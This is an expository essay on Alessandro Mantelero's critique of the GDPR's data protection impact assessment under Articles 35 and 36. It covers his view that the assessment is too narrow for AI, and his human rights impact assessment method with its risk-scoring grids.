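# Alessandro Mantelero on the GDPR's data protection impact assessment and its limits

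## What Articles 35 and 36 require and how Mantelero reads them

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's main law on personal data and has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers organisations in the EU, and those outside it that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. Under Article 35, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts any processing likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Under Article 36, if its planned safeguards would still leave a high risk, it must also consult the supervisory authority, the public body that enforces data protection law in a country or region.

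Alessandro Mantelero is a law scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin. By the time the GDPR applied, he had published on the right to be forgotten (2013), the failings of consent as a protection for consumers (2014) and the interests that groups have in data protection (2016). His reading of the two articles comes mainly from a report he wrote with two Turin colleagues, Shaira Thobani and Samantha Maria Esposito, for VIRT-EU, a three-year EU-funded project on ethics in technology design. They finished it in December 2017, five months before the GDPR applied, so they worked from the text and its first official guidelines, before there was any practice to study. The guidelines came from the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board.

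Mantelero, Thobani and Esposito (2017), in *First report*, explain the new duty through the history of computing. In the 1970s only governments and large companies owned computers, and ordinary people could not understand what the machines did. Early data protection laws put the burden on whoever ran the database and left no room for individual consent. As computers spread, lawmakers gave consent a larger role, but in practice it came to mean accepting terms and conditions. A supermarket customer in the 1990s understood that a loyalty card recorded purchases in return for a discount. The same customer now does not know that the purchases are used to predict health or creditworthiness, and could not check the prediction anyway. They argue that big data has brought back the conditions of the mainframe era, which is why the law again places responsibility on the controller. They welcome this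 but argue that the DPIA is too closely tied to stated purposes and too focused on individuals.

### When a controller must carry out an assessment

Mantelero and his colleagues describe three levels of effort. At the lowest, Articles 24 and 32 require every controller to take measures appropriate to the risk, with no formal procedure. If the processing is likely to pose a high risk, Article 35 requires a documented DPIA. If the risk is still high after the planned safeguards, Article 36 also requires prior consultation. They compare this to triage, since a team running a harmless mailing list should not have to fill in the forms meant for a hospital database. A controller can also move between levels when it reviews its processing and finds that the risk has risen or fallen.

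A lot hangs on the words "high risk", and the GDPR does not define them. Mantelero and colleagues regret this, but they also think it follows from the kind of judgement involved, because a controller can only weigh threats to rights case by case. Article 35(3) does name three situations in which an assessment is always due:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
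- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health data, or of data on criminal convictions;
- systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area on a large scale.

The first case covers decisions based on automated processing, even if that is not their only basis, so a bank that screens loan applicants against a credit database is covered even if an employee signs the refusal. The other two cases depend on "large scale", which Mantelero finds vague. Recital 91 (recitals are the non-binding explanations at the front of an EU law) refers to a "considerable amount" of data at regional, national or supranational level. He objects that nobody knows when an amount becomes considerable, and that territory is a poor measure for a cloud service whose data keep moving. The Working Party suggested considering the number of people, the volume or range of data, the duration and the geographical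 extent. It counted processing by a hospital of any size as large-scale, but not processing by a doctor practising alone. This guidance settles some cases, but the geographical factor brings back the territorial measure he objected to.

Controllers can be fined for failing to carry out a proper DPIA. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025), in *What could possibly go wrong?*, cite a Dutch financial services provider that the national authority fined in 2023 for failing to do so before processing sensitive data on a large scale.

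Under Article 35(4), each national authority must publish a list of processing that needs a DPIA. Article 35(5) also allows it to publish a list of processing that needs none. Mantelero has doubts about the exempting list because it rules out high risk for a whole kind of processing in advance, while risk analysis depends on the particulars, and a controller can sometimes infer sensitive facts from data that look harmless. This is a fair objection to broad exemptions, but a weaker one to narrow exemptions, such as for a single doctor's patient files. The Working Party advised controllers to do the assessment in doubtful cases, which he finds in keeping with a law that puts rights first.

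### What the assessment contains

Article 35(7) requires an impact assessment to include at least four things. The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out the measures that will address those risks and demonstrate compliance.

Mantelero insists that a controller should assess necessity and proportionality before risk. It should first design its processing around the GDPR's basic principles, including purpose limitation (collecting data for a stated purpose and keeping to it) and data minimisation (taking no more data than the purpose needs). If the processing doesn't meet these principles, there is no reason to ask how risky it is. For example, if an app's maker can't say why the app copies users' contact lists, the copying is unlawful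 however well the maker encrypts the lists. Article 35(7) does not make one step conditional on the other, and Kloza and colleagues describe them as running in parallel. Mantelero's order is still useful in practice because it stops a controller from using a low risk score to excuse collecting data it never needed.

The risk has two components, likelihood and severity. Likelihood depends on the sources of risk, such as a careless employee or an outside attacker, and on the weaknesses they can exploit, such as outdated software. Severity depends on the nature and amount of the information and on how many people are exposed. If both are high, the controller should redesign the product or process to reduce both. If a grave outcome is very unlikely, the controller can concentrate on reducing one of the two. Mantelero acknowledges that this scheme comes from general risk management and that only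 the priority given to rights is specific to data protection. Its language of attackers and vulnerabilities fits a data leak much better than a scoring system that works exactly as designed and still treats people unfairly.

In practice, the work begins by mapping what data is processed, whom it concerns, who handles it and where it is sent. Lawyers and engineers then redesign the processing together, for example by shortening storage periods, replacing names with codes or splitting a database. Mantelero wants this to start at the earliest stage of development, since a DPIA written just before launch can change little. One assessment can cover several similar operations, and towns that install the same camera system can share one. A maker of medical equipment may assess its product in general, but the hospital that uses the equipment must still assess its own use.

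Article 35(9) tells the controller to seek the views of data subjects, the people whose data it processes, or of their representatives. The duty applies only "where appropriate" and must not harm commercial or public interests or the security of the processing. The Working Party suggested surveying future customers or putting a formal question to a trade union, and wanted controllers to record their reasons if they asked nobody or went against the answers. Mantelero accepts that companies may fear the feedback, but argues that it can give them a better picture of the risks. He says trade secrets can go in a confidential annex. The duty is still weak, because the controller decides whether asking is appropriate.

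### Rights and benefits

Under what Mantelero calls the risk/benefit approach, an assessor adds up all the expected harms, adds up all the expected benefits and compares the totals. A big enough profit can then outweigh a loss of privacy. The rights-based approach keeps the two off the same scale. The assessor asks how the processing could harm fundamental rights and how to reduce or exclude that harm, and ordinary benefits cannot buy it off. Only weightier interests or other rights can justify an intrusion, after a balancing test. He holds that EU lawmakers chose this approach, and cites Article 35's concern with risks to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons". Kloza and colleagues read the GDPR in much the same way: risk there covers negative consequences only. (Lawyers also call the GDPR "risk-based", meaning that duties grow with the risk. That is a separate matter and conflicts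 with neither view.)

The *Google Spain* judgment of 2014, which Mantelero cites, can illustrate the difference between a risk/benefit assessment and a rights-based one. Mario Costeja González wanted Google to stop listing links to old information about him. A risk/benefit assessment supports Google, because it weighs one man's discomfort against the revenue and convenience of a complete index over millions of searches. The EU's Court of Justice held that the operator's economic interest alone could not justify such a serious interference with a person's rights. A rights-based assessment therefore excludes the revenue, but Google can still appeal to the public's interest in finding the information, because freedom of information is itself a right.

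The separation is less clear than this example suggests. Recital 4 of the GDPR names the freedom to conduct a business among the fundamental rights that data protection has to be balanced against, so a company has some room to present a commercial interest as a right. In Mantelero's own example, body scanners intrude on intimacy and social freedom, yet he says that a legal assessment should take account of the security they bring. In a DPIA, the controller is the first to decide which interests are weighty enough to count. Quelle (2018), in *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation*, argues that attention to risk could move practice away from box-ticking and towards real protection of rights, but that it relies on controllers to work out what such protection means.

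Cost becomes relevant again at a later stage. Article 32 lets a controller consider the "costs of implementation" when it chooses security measures, and Recital 94 refers to "reasonable" means of reducing a risk. Mantelero takes a reasonable measure to be one available at an affordable cost, which he treats as a matter of proportionality. On this view, cost affects how much a controller must do to protect a right, but not how much the right matters. *If it ain’t broke, don’t fix it?*, a collection of ten proposed amendments that Kloza, Drechsler and colleagues published in January 2026, includes a proposal to remove cost from Article 32. The stated reasons are that a controller's costs are hard to prove, that "implementation" leaves out maintenance, and that the protection of rights should not be reduced to a question of money. Under the present text, a controller that finds every adequate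 safeguard too expensive must consult the supervisory authority before it goes ahead.

### When a high risk remains

Article 36(1) is badly worded. It requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority where the DPIA shows that the risk would be high "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". Read literally, this would send nearly every DPIA to the authority, since a likely high risk is the reason for doing one. Mantelero follows the Working Party's guidelines, under which consultation depends on the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the planned safeguards are taken into account.

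The controller sends the authority the DPIA, the purposes and means of the processing, and the planned safeguards. If the authority thinks the processing would infringe the GDPR, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice. It can add six weeks for a complex case if it tells the controller within the first month, and it can suspend these deadlines while it waits for information. National law may also require prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, including social protection and public health.

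According to Mantelero and colleagues, if the risk is still high after the controller has assessed it correctly and taken every reasonable measure, the authority must stop the processing. The text that the European Parliament and Council adopted does not require this. Under Article 36(2), the authority has to give advice and "may use any of its powers", which include a ban and a fine. It does so when it believes that the processing would infringe the GDPR, "in particular" because the controller has insufficiently identified or mitigated the risk. A controller that has done everything reasonable does not obviously meet that condition.

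The argument for the stricter reading is that if rights take priority, a threat to them that nobody can reduce makes the processing unlawful, even with the person's consent, and an authority ought to stop unlawful processing. But this duty comes from the theory, not the wording. The three authors themselves find it unclear whether an authority could exceptionally allow such processing after a wider balancing of interests. It is safer to say that the authority can stop the processing and will often have good reason to.

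### What the risk is a risk of

They similarly misdescribe Recital 75 as a long list of cases in which processing is unlawful. Kloza and colleagues more accurately call it a non-exhaustive list of possible damage, such as discrimination, identity theft, financial loss and harm to reputation. The recital lists risks for controllers to look for but doesn't prohibit any processing. It even mentions the processing of children's data, which every school does lawfully. Mantelero draws a sounder point from the same recital. Because it includes discrimination and any "significant economic or social disadvantage", he argues that a DPIA that covers only data security is incomplete.

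Raphaël Gellert, another scholar of data protection law, doubts that the GDPR measures risks to rights in this direct way. He notes that under Article 35(1) a high risk to rights and freedoms triggers the assessment, but the controller must then assess the impact on "the protection of personal data". Gellert resolves this mismatch by reading the risk as a compliance risk, meaning how likely the processing is to break the GDPR's rules and how seriously. He treats violations of other rights as consequences of breaking those rules, which the controller considers when it decides whether to go ahead. An advantage of this reading is that the data protection principles apply in every case, and controllers cannot bargain over them in the name of risk management.

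Mantelero also wants the principles to hold, but he has the controller comply first and then ask what could still go wrong. Suppose a lender's scoring system has a legal basis, a stated purpose and accurate data, but still turns down people from poor districts more often than others. Mantelero thinks a DPIA should reveal exactly this kind of problem. On Gellert's account, it counts as a risk only if someone can tie it to a breach of the GDPR, perhaps of the broad principle that processing must be fair.

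Kloza and colleagues are closer to Mantelero. They define a risk to rights as a possible negative consequence of processing for people, affecting any fundamental right, whether or not it causes damage. In their view, a controller must make reasonable efforts to identify such risks but is not liable merely because something it could not have foreseen happens. They treat fines, compensation claims and a lost reputation as the controller's own risks, which belong in a separate process. This last point does not really answer Gellert, whose compliance risk is more than the fear of a fine. Article 35(7) is a better answer because it requires separate assessments of necessity and proportionality and of risks to rights. The assessment of risks would add little if it only measured the chance of breaking the rules. Gellert can reply that under Article 36(2) the authority's response depends on whether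 the processing would infringe the GDPR. So Mantelero seems right about what a controller has to examine, while Gellert's reading better describes what an authority can enforce.

Many assessors do neither job well. Kloza, who wrote on Articles 35 and 36 in the 2026 collection, lists DPIAs that cover security but not rights, assess necessity or proportionality but not both, or leave out how the assessors arrived at a risk level. The list rests largely on two surveys of EU institutions, which are subject to a parallel regulation, so it is indirect evidence about companies.

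### Proposals to change the two articles

As of early December 2026, Articles 35 and 36 still apply as adopted in 2016. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and the EU's rules on cookies, data sharing and AI. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the advertised saving at €5 billion by 2029. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the GDPR's present definition of personal data. The Swedish business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports in an undated notice, *Digital Omnibus*, that a split in the European Parliament's largest group, the centre-right EPP, led to a pause in negotiations.

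The Commission's draft would replace the national lists under Article 35 with EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA, and would add a common template and method. A company working in several countries would follow one set of lists instead of several. Mantelero's complaint about exemptions would remain, and an ill-judged exemption would apply across the EU. Even with a longer list of high-risk cases, controllers would still have to judge for themselves any processing that its drafters had not foreseen.

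Kloza's redraft of the two articles, written before the Commission's proposal, would change more. It would define risk in the ordinary sense, as likelihood combined with severity, so that assessors stop confusing threats to rights with security failures or non-compliance. It would add large-scale processing of children's data to the cases that always need a DPIA, and require controllers that consult nobody to justify that choice. The European Data Protection Board would decide which further processing needs a DPIA and keep the decision under review. Prior consultation would have a single three-month deadline, and the authority's opinion would bind the authority but not the controller, which would give companies a reason to consult it. This would also take the law further from Mantelero's view that an authority faced with a high residual risk must say no.

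## Why Mantelero finds the assessment too narrow for AI

Writing about big data in 2017, Mantelero and colleagues raised two objections to the DPIA that are more fundamental than problems with its lists and deadlines. First, a DPIA tests processing against the purpose the controller set when it collected the data, but data analysis often finds uses later. Second, and more seriously in their view, it concentrates on harm to individuals and so misses harm to groups and to society. In *Beyond Data*, Mantelero (2022) applies both objections to AI. He thinks AI is distinctive less because it resembles human thought than because it uses so much data and it is hard to follow what it does with them.

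### Purposes found after collection

The test of necessity and proportionality depends on the stated purpose, so it works well when the controller knows what it will use the data for. An airline that records miles to award free flights can say which data it needs and why. An analyst who runs a learning algorithm over the same records often can't, because the aim is to find patterns that nobody suspected. The records might turn out to predict who will fall behind on a loan. Mantelero calls this the "transformative" use of data, a term he takes from the lawyers Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky.

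If the controller states a narrow purpose, its DPIA will not cover later uses of the data, but if it states a broad one, such as improving its services, almost any processing will pass the necessity test. Mantelero observes that descriptions of purposes are becoming more generic. He adds that this also undermines consent, because people cannot make an informed choice about a use that the company itself has not thought of. A longer notice would not help if readers can't follow how the system works.

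The GDPR partly answers this objection. The Article 29 Working Party said in 2013 that a purpose like "improving users' experience" is usually too vague without more detail. A controller that wants to reuse data for a new purpose must normally check that it is compatible with the original one, and Article 35(11) requires the controller to review its DPIA when the risk changes. The airline could not rely on an assessment about free flights to start selling credit predictions. But these rules only help if the controller notices that an exploratory finding has become a new purpose, and outsiders rarely see when that happens. The objection is therefore mostly about timing and enforcement, which may be why Mantelero and his colleagues ranked it below the other one.

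### Groups that exist only in the data

Mantelero argues that the DPIA leaves out what he calls the collective dimension of data protection, meaning the interests that groups have in how others use data, beyond their members' individual interests. He notes that companies and public bodies often use analytics to predict how a type of person will behave and have little interest in any single customer or citizen. An algorithm sorts people into clusters by their shopping habits, lifestyle, online behaviour or personal contacts, and the company then sets a price or makes an offer for the whole cluster.

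Mantelero and colleagues take an example from a 2014 report by the US Federal Trade Commission on data brokers. One marketing category, "financially challenged", covered people of working age with very low incomes, many of them single parents. The category's description also included low loyalty to any bank and a preference for having what they wanted today. A single parent in this category who is careful with money may still get offers designed for people who are not. She does not know that the category exists or who else is in it, and she may drop out of it next month when her data change.

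This makes it hard for the members to defend themselves. Employees know who their colleagues are, and a trade union can examine a plan for workplace surveillance on their behalf. People in a cluster don't know each other, and Mantelero and his colleagues find it hard to imagine them appointing representatives. The model they prefer is consumer law, where associations and public authorities act for people who have never met. Article 80 of the GDPR already lets certain non-profit bodies bring complaints for data subjects, but somebody first has to discover that the group exists. Mantelero and his colleagues think an assessment made in advance is the best chance of finding out, because lawsuits usually need a visible injury, and a biased profile is much harder to spot than a dangerous product.

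They also insist that a group's interest is more than the sum of what its members want. Customers disagree about personalised prices, for example, and residents disagree about how much police surveillance they want. They compare data protection to environmental protection, which a society can treat as a common value even though its members disagree about particular measures. To decide what is good for a group when its members disagree, they propose starting from the international charters of fundamental rights and then weighing the competing interests in each context, with the people and organisations affected taking part. This gives an assessor a starting point, but it won't settle a real dispute within the group.

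The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. A company can anonymise this data, use it to build a profile of a group, and make decisions based on that profile. Because nothing in the profile links back to particular people, they cannot ask to see or correct the data. Mantelero and his colleagues point out that such analysis may not count as processing personal data, in which case Article 35 does not apply.

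The gap is narrower than this suggests. They themselves cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who observed that a profile may become personal data again once someone links it to an identifiable person, as in credit scoring. To refuse a loan, a bank has to apply the profile to a named applicant, and the GDPR covers that. The GDPR may not cover the building of the profile, or decisions that never single anyone out, such as a city's choice of which districts get better bus services.

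Discrimination law does not fully close the gap either. Recital 71 of the GDPR warns against automated decisions that discriminate by racial or ethnic origin, political opinion, religion, trade union membership, genetic or health status, or sexual orientation. The main EU equality directives also rely on lists of protected characteristics. An algorithm can group people by a trait that is on none of these lists, such as moving house often, and a company may be free to treat that group worse. However, EU law also restricts indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and Mantelero (2018), in *AI and Big Data*, notes that the list in Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights is open-ended. But the directives offer little help to a group whose members have only a low income in common.

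### A car insurer's DPIA

Mantelero and colleagues use the American insurer Progressive as one of their examples. Drivers who wanted its best rates had to install a monitoring device in their cars, and the system counted late-night driving against them. Drunk and reckless driving is more common at night, but people on low incomes are also more likely to work night shifts. A cleaner driving home sober at three in the morning therefore helped to pay for the risks created by drunk drivers. The GDPR did not apply to Progressive's American customers, but suppose an insurer in the EU planned the same scheme and worked through the four things that a DPIA must contain.

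The description of the processing would cover the device, the data it records and the purpose of pricing insurance policies by risk. It would list time of day as one input among several. It would probably not reveal the problem, because the device records when people drive but not why.

The scheme would probably also pass the test of necessity and proportionality. If trips at night lead to more claims, the time of a trip is relevant to the purpose and easy to justify. Data minimisation even works against the cleaner, because the insurer would need more data, such as her job or working hours, to tell her apart from a party-goer. A good assessor might object that the hour is a crude sign of drunkenness and ask whether data on speed and braking would do instead. That change would help the cleaner, but only by accident, since the assessor would not have considered how the scheme affects her.

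The insurer could catch the problem when it assesses the risks to rights and freedoms. Recital 75 lists both discrimination and social disadvantage, but to find them the assessor has to compare what different groups pay, by occupation or, if the insurer doesn't hold that information, by district. An assessor who thinks about one typical driver at a time will miss the pattern, because each driver agreed to the device, the data are accurate, nothing has leaked and the extra charge may be small. An assessor using a checklist copied from Recital 71 would miss it too, because that recital doesn't list low income.

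The safeguards then depend on what the assessor found. If the assessment lists a hacker stealing location data as the main risk, the insurer will encrypt the records and delete them sooner, but the cleaner will pay the same price as before. If the assessor has identified the burden on shift workers, the insurer can drop the night-time factor, cap it or exempt regular commuting. The insurer could quickly learn about the problem by asking a union of hospital or cleaning staff, but Article 35(9) lets the insurer decide whether to ask.

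Mantelero and his colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than the example supports. Article 35 allows an assessment to cover this kind of harm, but it does not require the comparison between groups that would reveal it.

Boston's StreetBump app, which used residents' smartphones to detect potholes, is a harder case because lower-income and older residents were less likely to own smartphones. The city noticed this bias and corrected for it. But the people at risk of neglected roads were largely those whose data the city did not have, and Article 35(7) requires an assessment of risks to "data subjects".

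### The law and the official templates

Mantelero criticizes both the law and how authorities apply it, and the evidence for the two criticisms differs. He and his colleagues welcome the breadth of Recital 75, but object that the law's operative articles do not provide an adequate way to assess the harms the recital lists. The insurance example supports this objection.

Mantelero's complaint about practice concerns the forms and guides that supervisory authorities publish for controllers. In 2018 he cited the first ones from the French, Spanish and Catalan authorities, along with a UK draft, but did not discuss them individually. He concluded that they gave social consequences no more attention than the older privacy impact assessments, which had centred on data quality and security. The French template fits this description well. In it, the controller rates three feared events, namely illegitimate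 access to data, unwanted changes to data and the disappearance of data. None of these covers a harm such as an unfair insurance price. The UK guidance fits less well, since the version that followed the draft included discrimination and lost access to services or opportunities among the things controllers should consider.

Mantelero repeated the charge in 2022, adding Spanish guidance from 2021. In *Impact Assessments and the Protection of Fundamental Rights* (2025), Pasqualone writes that the Italian and French models are not binding and are often too general for complex or risky processing. Her complaint is mainly about lack of detail, and a template can be vague without being confined to security. Mantelero's charge is fair for some of the early documents but unproven for the current ones, because neither author compares the templates that controllers use in 2026. If the common EU template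 that the Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus were adopted, controllers across the EU would repeat any omission in it.

Mantelero also criticises how authorities and courts explain their decisions. He accepts that they consider rights other than privacy, but says they seldom show how they weighed them. They tend to argue from the GDPR's listed principles, or to declare a practice disproportionate without saying which interests they compared. His example from the courts is *Google Spain*, where the judges introduced their finding on economic interest with the words "it is clear". The result may be right, but a developer who reads such a ruling learns little about which values to consider in the next product.

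This is a reasonable criticism of the reasoning, but the evidence for it is old. Mantelero cites twelve documents from authorities in Italy, Spain, Belgium and France, dated from 1994 to early 2018. All of them predate the application of the GDPR, and he cites the same twelve in 2022.

### Widening the DPIA from within

Several lawyers think that the DPIA can already do much of what Mantelero wants. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines say that "rights and freedoms" in Article 35 primarily concerns privacy but may also involve freedom of speech, thought, movement, conscience and religion, the right to liberty, and the prohibition of discrimination. In a 2014 statement, the Working Party also included "a general societal impact" among the effects to consider, with loss of social trust as an example. Mantelero cites both documents. They are a good answer to the claim that the law is only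 about individual privacy, but they are guidance and do not tell a controller how to measure a loss of social trust.

Pasqualone describes two rival readings of Article 35. Under the narrow reading, which is close to Gellert's, a DPIA checks compliance with the GDPR and need not examine effects on other rights. Under the broad reading, it covers every fundamental right that EU law protects. She defends the broad reading by arguing that most of the GDPR's rules govern how controllers process data and prohibit few uses outright, so a company can follow them all and still interfere unacceptably with people's rights. She sees the DPIA as a substantive safeguard meant to make up for this weakness. She reads the Italian authority's 2024 decision on ChatGPT as support because it linked the lack of a prior assessment to possible serious harm to vulnerable people, especially children.

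Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri, two scholars of technology law, proposed in 2021 to build on the DPIA to assess algorithms. According to Pasqualone, they see it as a commitment to protect "individual rights to a fair algorithmic process". She also draws on them to argue that data protection law should cover collective interests, particularly for AI. Under this approach, the insurer would have to check its pricing system for error, bias and unfairness as part of its ordinary DPIA. This would require no new law, and authorities could use their existing powers.

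Some evidence suggests that authorities are moving in this direction. In *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments*, Dewitte reviewed 177 decisions that 26 authorities in 24 countries issued under the GDPR up to the end of 2023. He studied data protection by design, the duty in Article 25 to build safeguards into processing from the start, which he reads together with Article 35. He grouped the decisions by the measures they called for, and in the largest group, authorities faulted controllers for a missing or inadequate risk assessment. He concludes that data protection by design works as a stand-in for an assessment of fundamental rights.

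Some of his cases go well beyond data security. The Belgian authority worried that an employer could use trade union data to discriminate against workers in promotions. The Hungarian authority fined Budapest Bank for using software that judged customers' emotions from their voices. The Danish authority criticised the municipality of Helsingør for failing to assess the risks of Google laptops in schools, and took into account that Google also makes money from advertising. These decisions weaken Mantelero's picture of authorities preoccupied with security. They are weaker evidence against his point about groups, because the controller can identify the workers, bank customers and pupils, and they know which group they belong to.

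Mantelero replies that such proposals remain within data protection "even at the cost of stretching its boundaries". That body of law still relies on stated purposes, limits on use and informed consent. AI makes all of these harder to apply, so a wider DPIA would still have the purpose problem. He also objects that data protection tends to absorb other rights. Almost anything can become data, so a lawyer can describe a loss of free speech or equal treatment as unfair processing, then argue about minimisation and proportionality without discussing the right itself. He wants assessors to consider each right separately, and designed the Human Rights, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (HRESIA) to do this. He adds that some AI systems use no personal data.

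This last point is the hardest to answer, because no interpretation of Article 35 can extend it to processing that the GDPR does not cover. Where the GDPR does apply, the objection that a broader DPIA stretches Article 35 is weaker, since a controller that considers free speech is reading the words "rights and freedoms" literally. Mantelero says in both 2018 and 2022 that his broader assessment matches what the EU legislator intended. If so, a broader DPIA would also carry out that intention, and controllers that failed to do one could be fined. It could help the cleaner who drives home at night, because the insurer holds her data and has to assess what it does with them. It would offer much less to a Boston resident without a smartphone, and nothing to people whom a company affects through profiles that stay anonymous throughout.

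## How he turns it into a human rights impact assessment

Mantelero wrote his reading of Article 35 for the VIRT-EU project, which also produced his first alternative to the DPIA. The Privacy, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (PESIA), begun in 2017, added ethical and social questions to a privacy assessment that developers would carry out themselves. In *Can a black box be trusted?* (2018), a post for the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, Mantelero explained where PESIA's values would come from. International human rights charters supplied a common baseline, and European court decisions on data processing would make it more specific. The project would add the values of the community concerned, which its researchers hoped to find by studying legal sources. For each product, a committee of experts would then identify the values most at stake.

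Mantelero later acknowledged that the legal part of PESIA dealt mostly with data protection, although the charters cover many rights. In 2018 he presented PESIA at a privacy workshop run by the UN human rights office in Geneva. Joe Cannataci, then the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, encouraged him to consider human rights as a whole, and discussions at the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights a few days later also led him in that direction. He outlined the resulting model, HRESIA, that year and developed it fully in *Beyond Data*. Its central part is a human rights impact assessment (HRIA), which examines how an activity may affect the whole range of human rights.

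### From a mandatory to a voluntary assessment

In 2014 Mantelero proposed a mandatory assessment of legal, ethical and social effects, because he wanted stronger safeguards for individuals. He presented the idea at conferences in Lisbon, Amsterdam and Berlin between 2014 and 2017, where several commentators, some of them from industry, worried about the resources it would take. He met similar difficulties while helping to draft guidelines on big data for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights. By 2018 he was recommending a voluntary assessment. He explained that businesses found a mandatory one too burdensome and complex, and that existing law had trouble going beyond data protection.

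These reasons concern what companies and lawmakers would accept. They don't show that a voluntary assessment would protect people as well as a mandatory one, and the companies most likely to cause harm have the least reason to volunteer. Mantelero seems to have given little weight to the complaint about cost. In *Artificial Intelligence and data protection*, a June 2018 draft report for the Council of Europe, he accepted that prior assessment might raise costs and delay products, but considered business mature enough to put its responsibility to people first. In *Beyond Data* he called HRESIA a possible candidate for a mandatory tool. By then the EU was debating its AI Act, which would require some assessments by law.

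### What he keeps and what he changes

HRESIA keeps the DPIA's main steps: assessment before use, ratings of likelihood and severity, safeguards and periodic review. It also keeps the focus on one product or operation at a time. Mantelero still wants assessors to ask what data the system uses and why, since this helps them see which other rights the system might affect.

The main change is that the assessor considers each affected right separately, whether or not the system uses personal data. The assessment also covers ethical and social values, because a system can pass a human rights assessment and still trouble the people it affects. Mantelero gives the example of people consenting to invasive or mass use of their biometric data, such as fingerprints or face scans.

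He also gives experts, and to a lesser extent affected people, a larger role. In the 2018 version, the questionnaire or the committee helps the controller decide whom to involve, and Mantelero accepts that outside involvement may be unnecessary when a single operation has little impact. The controller therefore keeps much the same discretion as it has under the words "where appropriate" in Article 35(9).

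Businesses were already using HRIAs, but on a larger scale. Outside assessors interview managers, experts and affected people about most of what a company does in one or more countries, which can take several months. The assessment of the Bisha Mine in Eritrea began in July 2013, and its final report came out in February 2014. Mantelero considers this too much for a small firm with one AI product. He adds that traditional HRIAs are often done after the event, to correct a company's policies, and often describe risks without grading them. He wants ratings that a design team can use while it can still change the product.

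For very large projects, he returns to something closer to the business model. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a data-driven district on Toronto's waterfront, where a new body called the Urban Data Trust would approve the collection and use of data. Each sensor or service might have passed its own assessment even as the whole project shifted public decisions to private actors. Mantelero therefore wants an independent team to assess such projects as a whole, in addition to their parts.

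### Which rights are at stake

An assessor who has to consider all human rights needs some idea of which ones are likely to be affected. In *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment*, Mantelero and Esposito (2021) drew a list of affected rights from real disputes rather than invented examples. They analysed more than 700 decisions and documents from data protection authorities in six countries, and concluded that human rights already underpin decisions about data use. Mantelero later summarised the values that recur besides privacy and data protection: non-discrimination, transparency, participation, human dignity, physical integrity and identity, and the freedoms of choice, expression, education and movement.

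Maria Samantha Esposito researched and wrote section 4.2 of the article, part of the section on how data use affects rights. According to the article, Mantelero wrote the rest. In his book, he traces his model to sections 1 to 3, 5 and 6, which he credits to himself.

The study gives assessors a realistic starting list, but it offers little evidence about systems that use no personal data, because its sample consists of matters that came before data protection authorities. It also supports the lawyers who want to widen the DPIA within data protection law, since it suggests that authorities already protect other rights under that law. Mantelero and Esposito, however, conclude that AI needs a more tailored approach.

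### The method step by step

The HRIA in *Beyond Data* begins with planning and scoping. The assessor describes the product, its data flows and its purposes, then identifies the rights it might affect and the relevant laws and court decisions in each country where it will be sold. The assessor also records existing policies and earlier assessments, and lists the people whose rights are at stake, the organisations responsible for the product (including suppliers), and others worth consulting.

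The assessor next collects data. For a large project this means fieldwork, but for a single product the assessor relies mainly on the product's features and on feedback from the people and organisations consulted. Experts then use this material and the decisions of courts and authorities to judge how the product could unlawfully restrict each right, even if it causes no material damage.

In the risk analysis, assessors rate each threatened right on four scales. Likelihood combines probability with exposure, which is the share of the relevant people at risk. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it. Mantelero gives each scale four levels so that assessors cannot settle on a middle one.

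| Score | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to overcome the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | Improbable or highly improbable | Few or very few people | Minor | No real problem, such as lost time or irritation |
| 2 (medium) | May occur | Some people | Significant | A few difficulties, such as extra costs, fear or stress |
| 3 (high) | High probability | The majority | Serious | Serious difficulties, such as economic loss or worse health |
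| 4 (very high) | Highly likely | Almost everyone | Serious or even irreversible | Perhaps impossible, as with lasting illness or death |

The assessor looks up the two scores for likelihood in this grid:

| | Probability 1 | Probability 2 | Probability 3 | Probability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposure 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Exposure 2** | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| **Exposure 3** | 3 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
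| **Exposure 4** | 4 | 7 | 12 | 15 |

Severity has a grid of its own:

| | Gravity 1 | Gravity 2 | Gravity 3 | Gravity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effort 1** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Effort 2** | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| **Effort 3** | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| **Effort 4** | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Mantelero sorts the results into four bands, again from low to very high. In his worked example, a likelihood of 1 or 2 is low, 3 is medium and 12 is very high, while a severity of 1 is low and 3 or 5 is medium. A final grid combines the likelihood and severity bands into an overall impact on the right being assessed. Very high likelihood with medium severity gives a high impact. Two medium bands, or one medium and one low, give a medium impact, and two low bands give a low impact.

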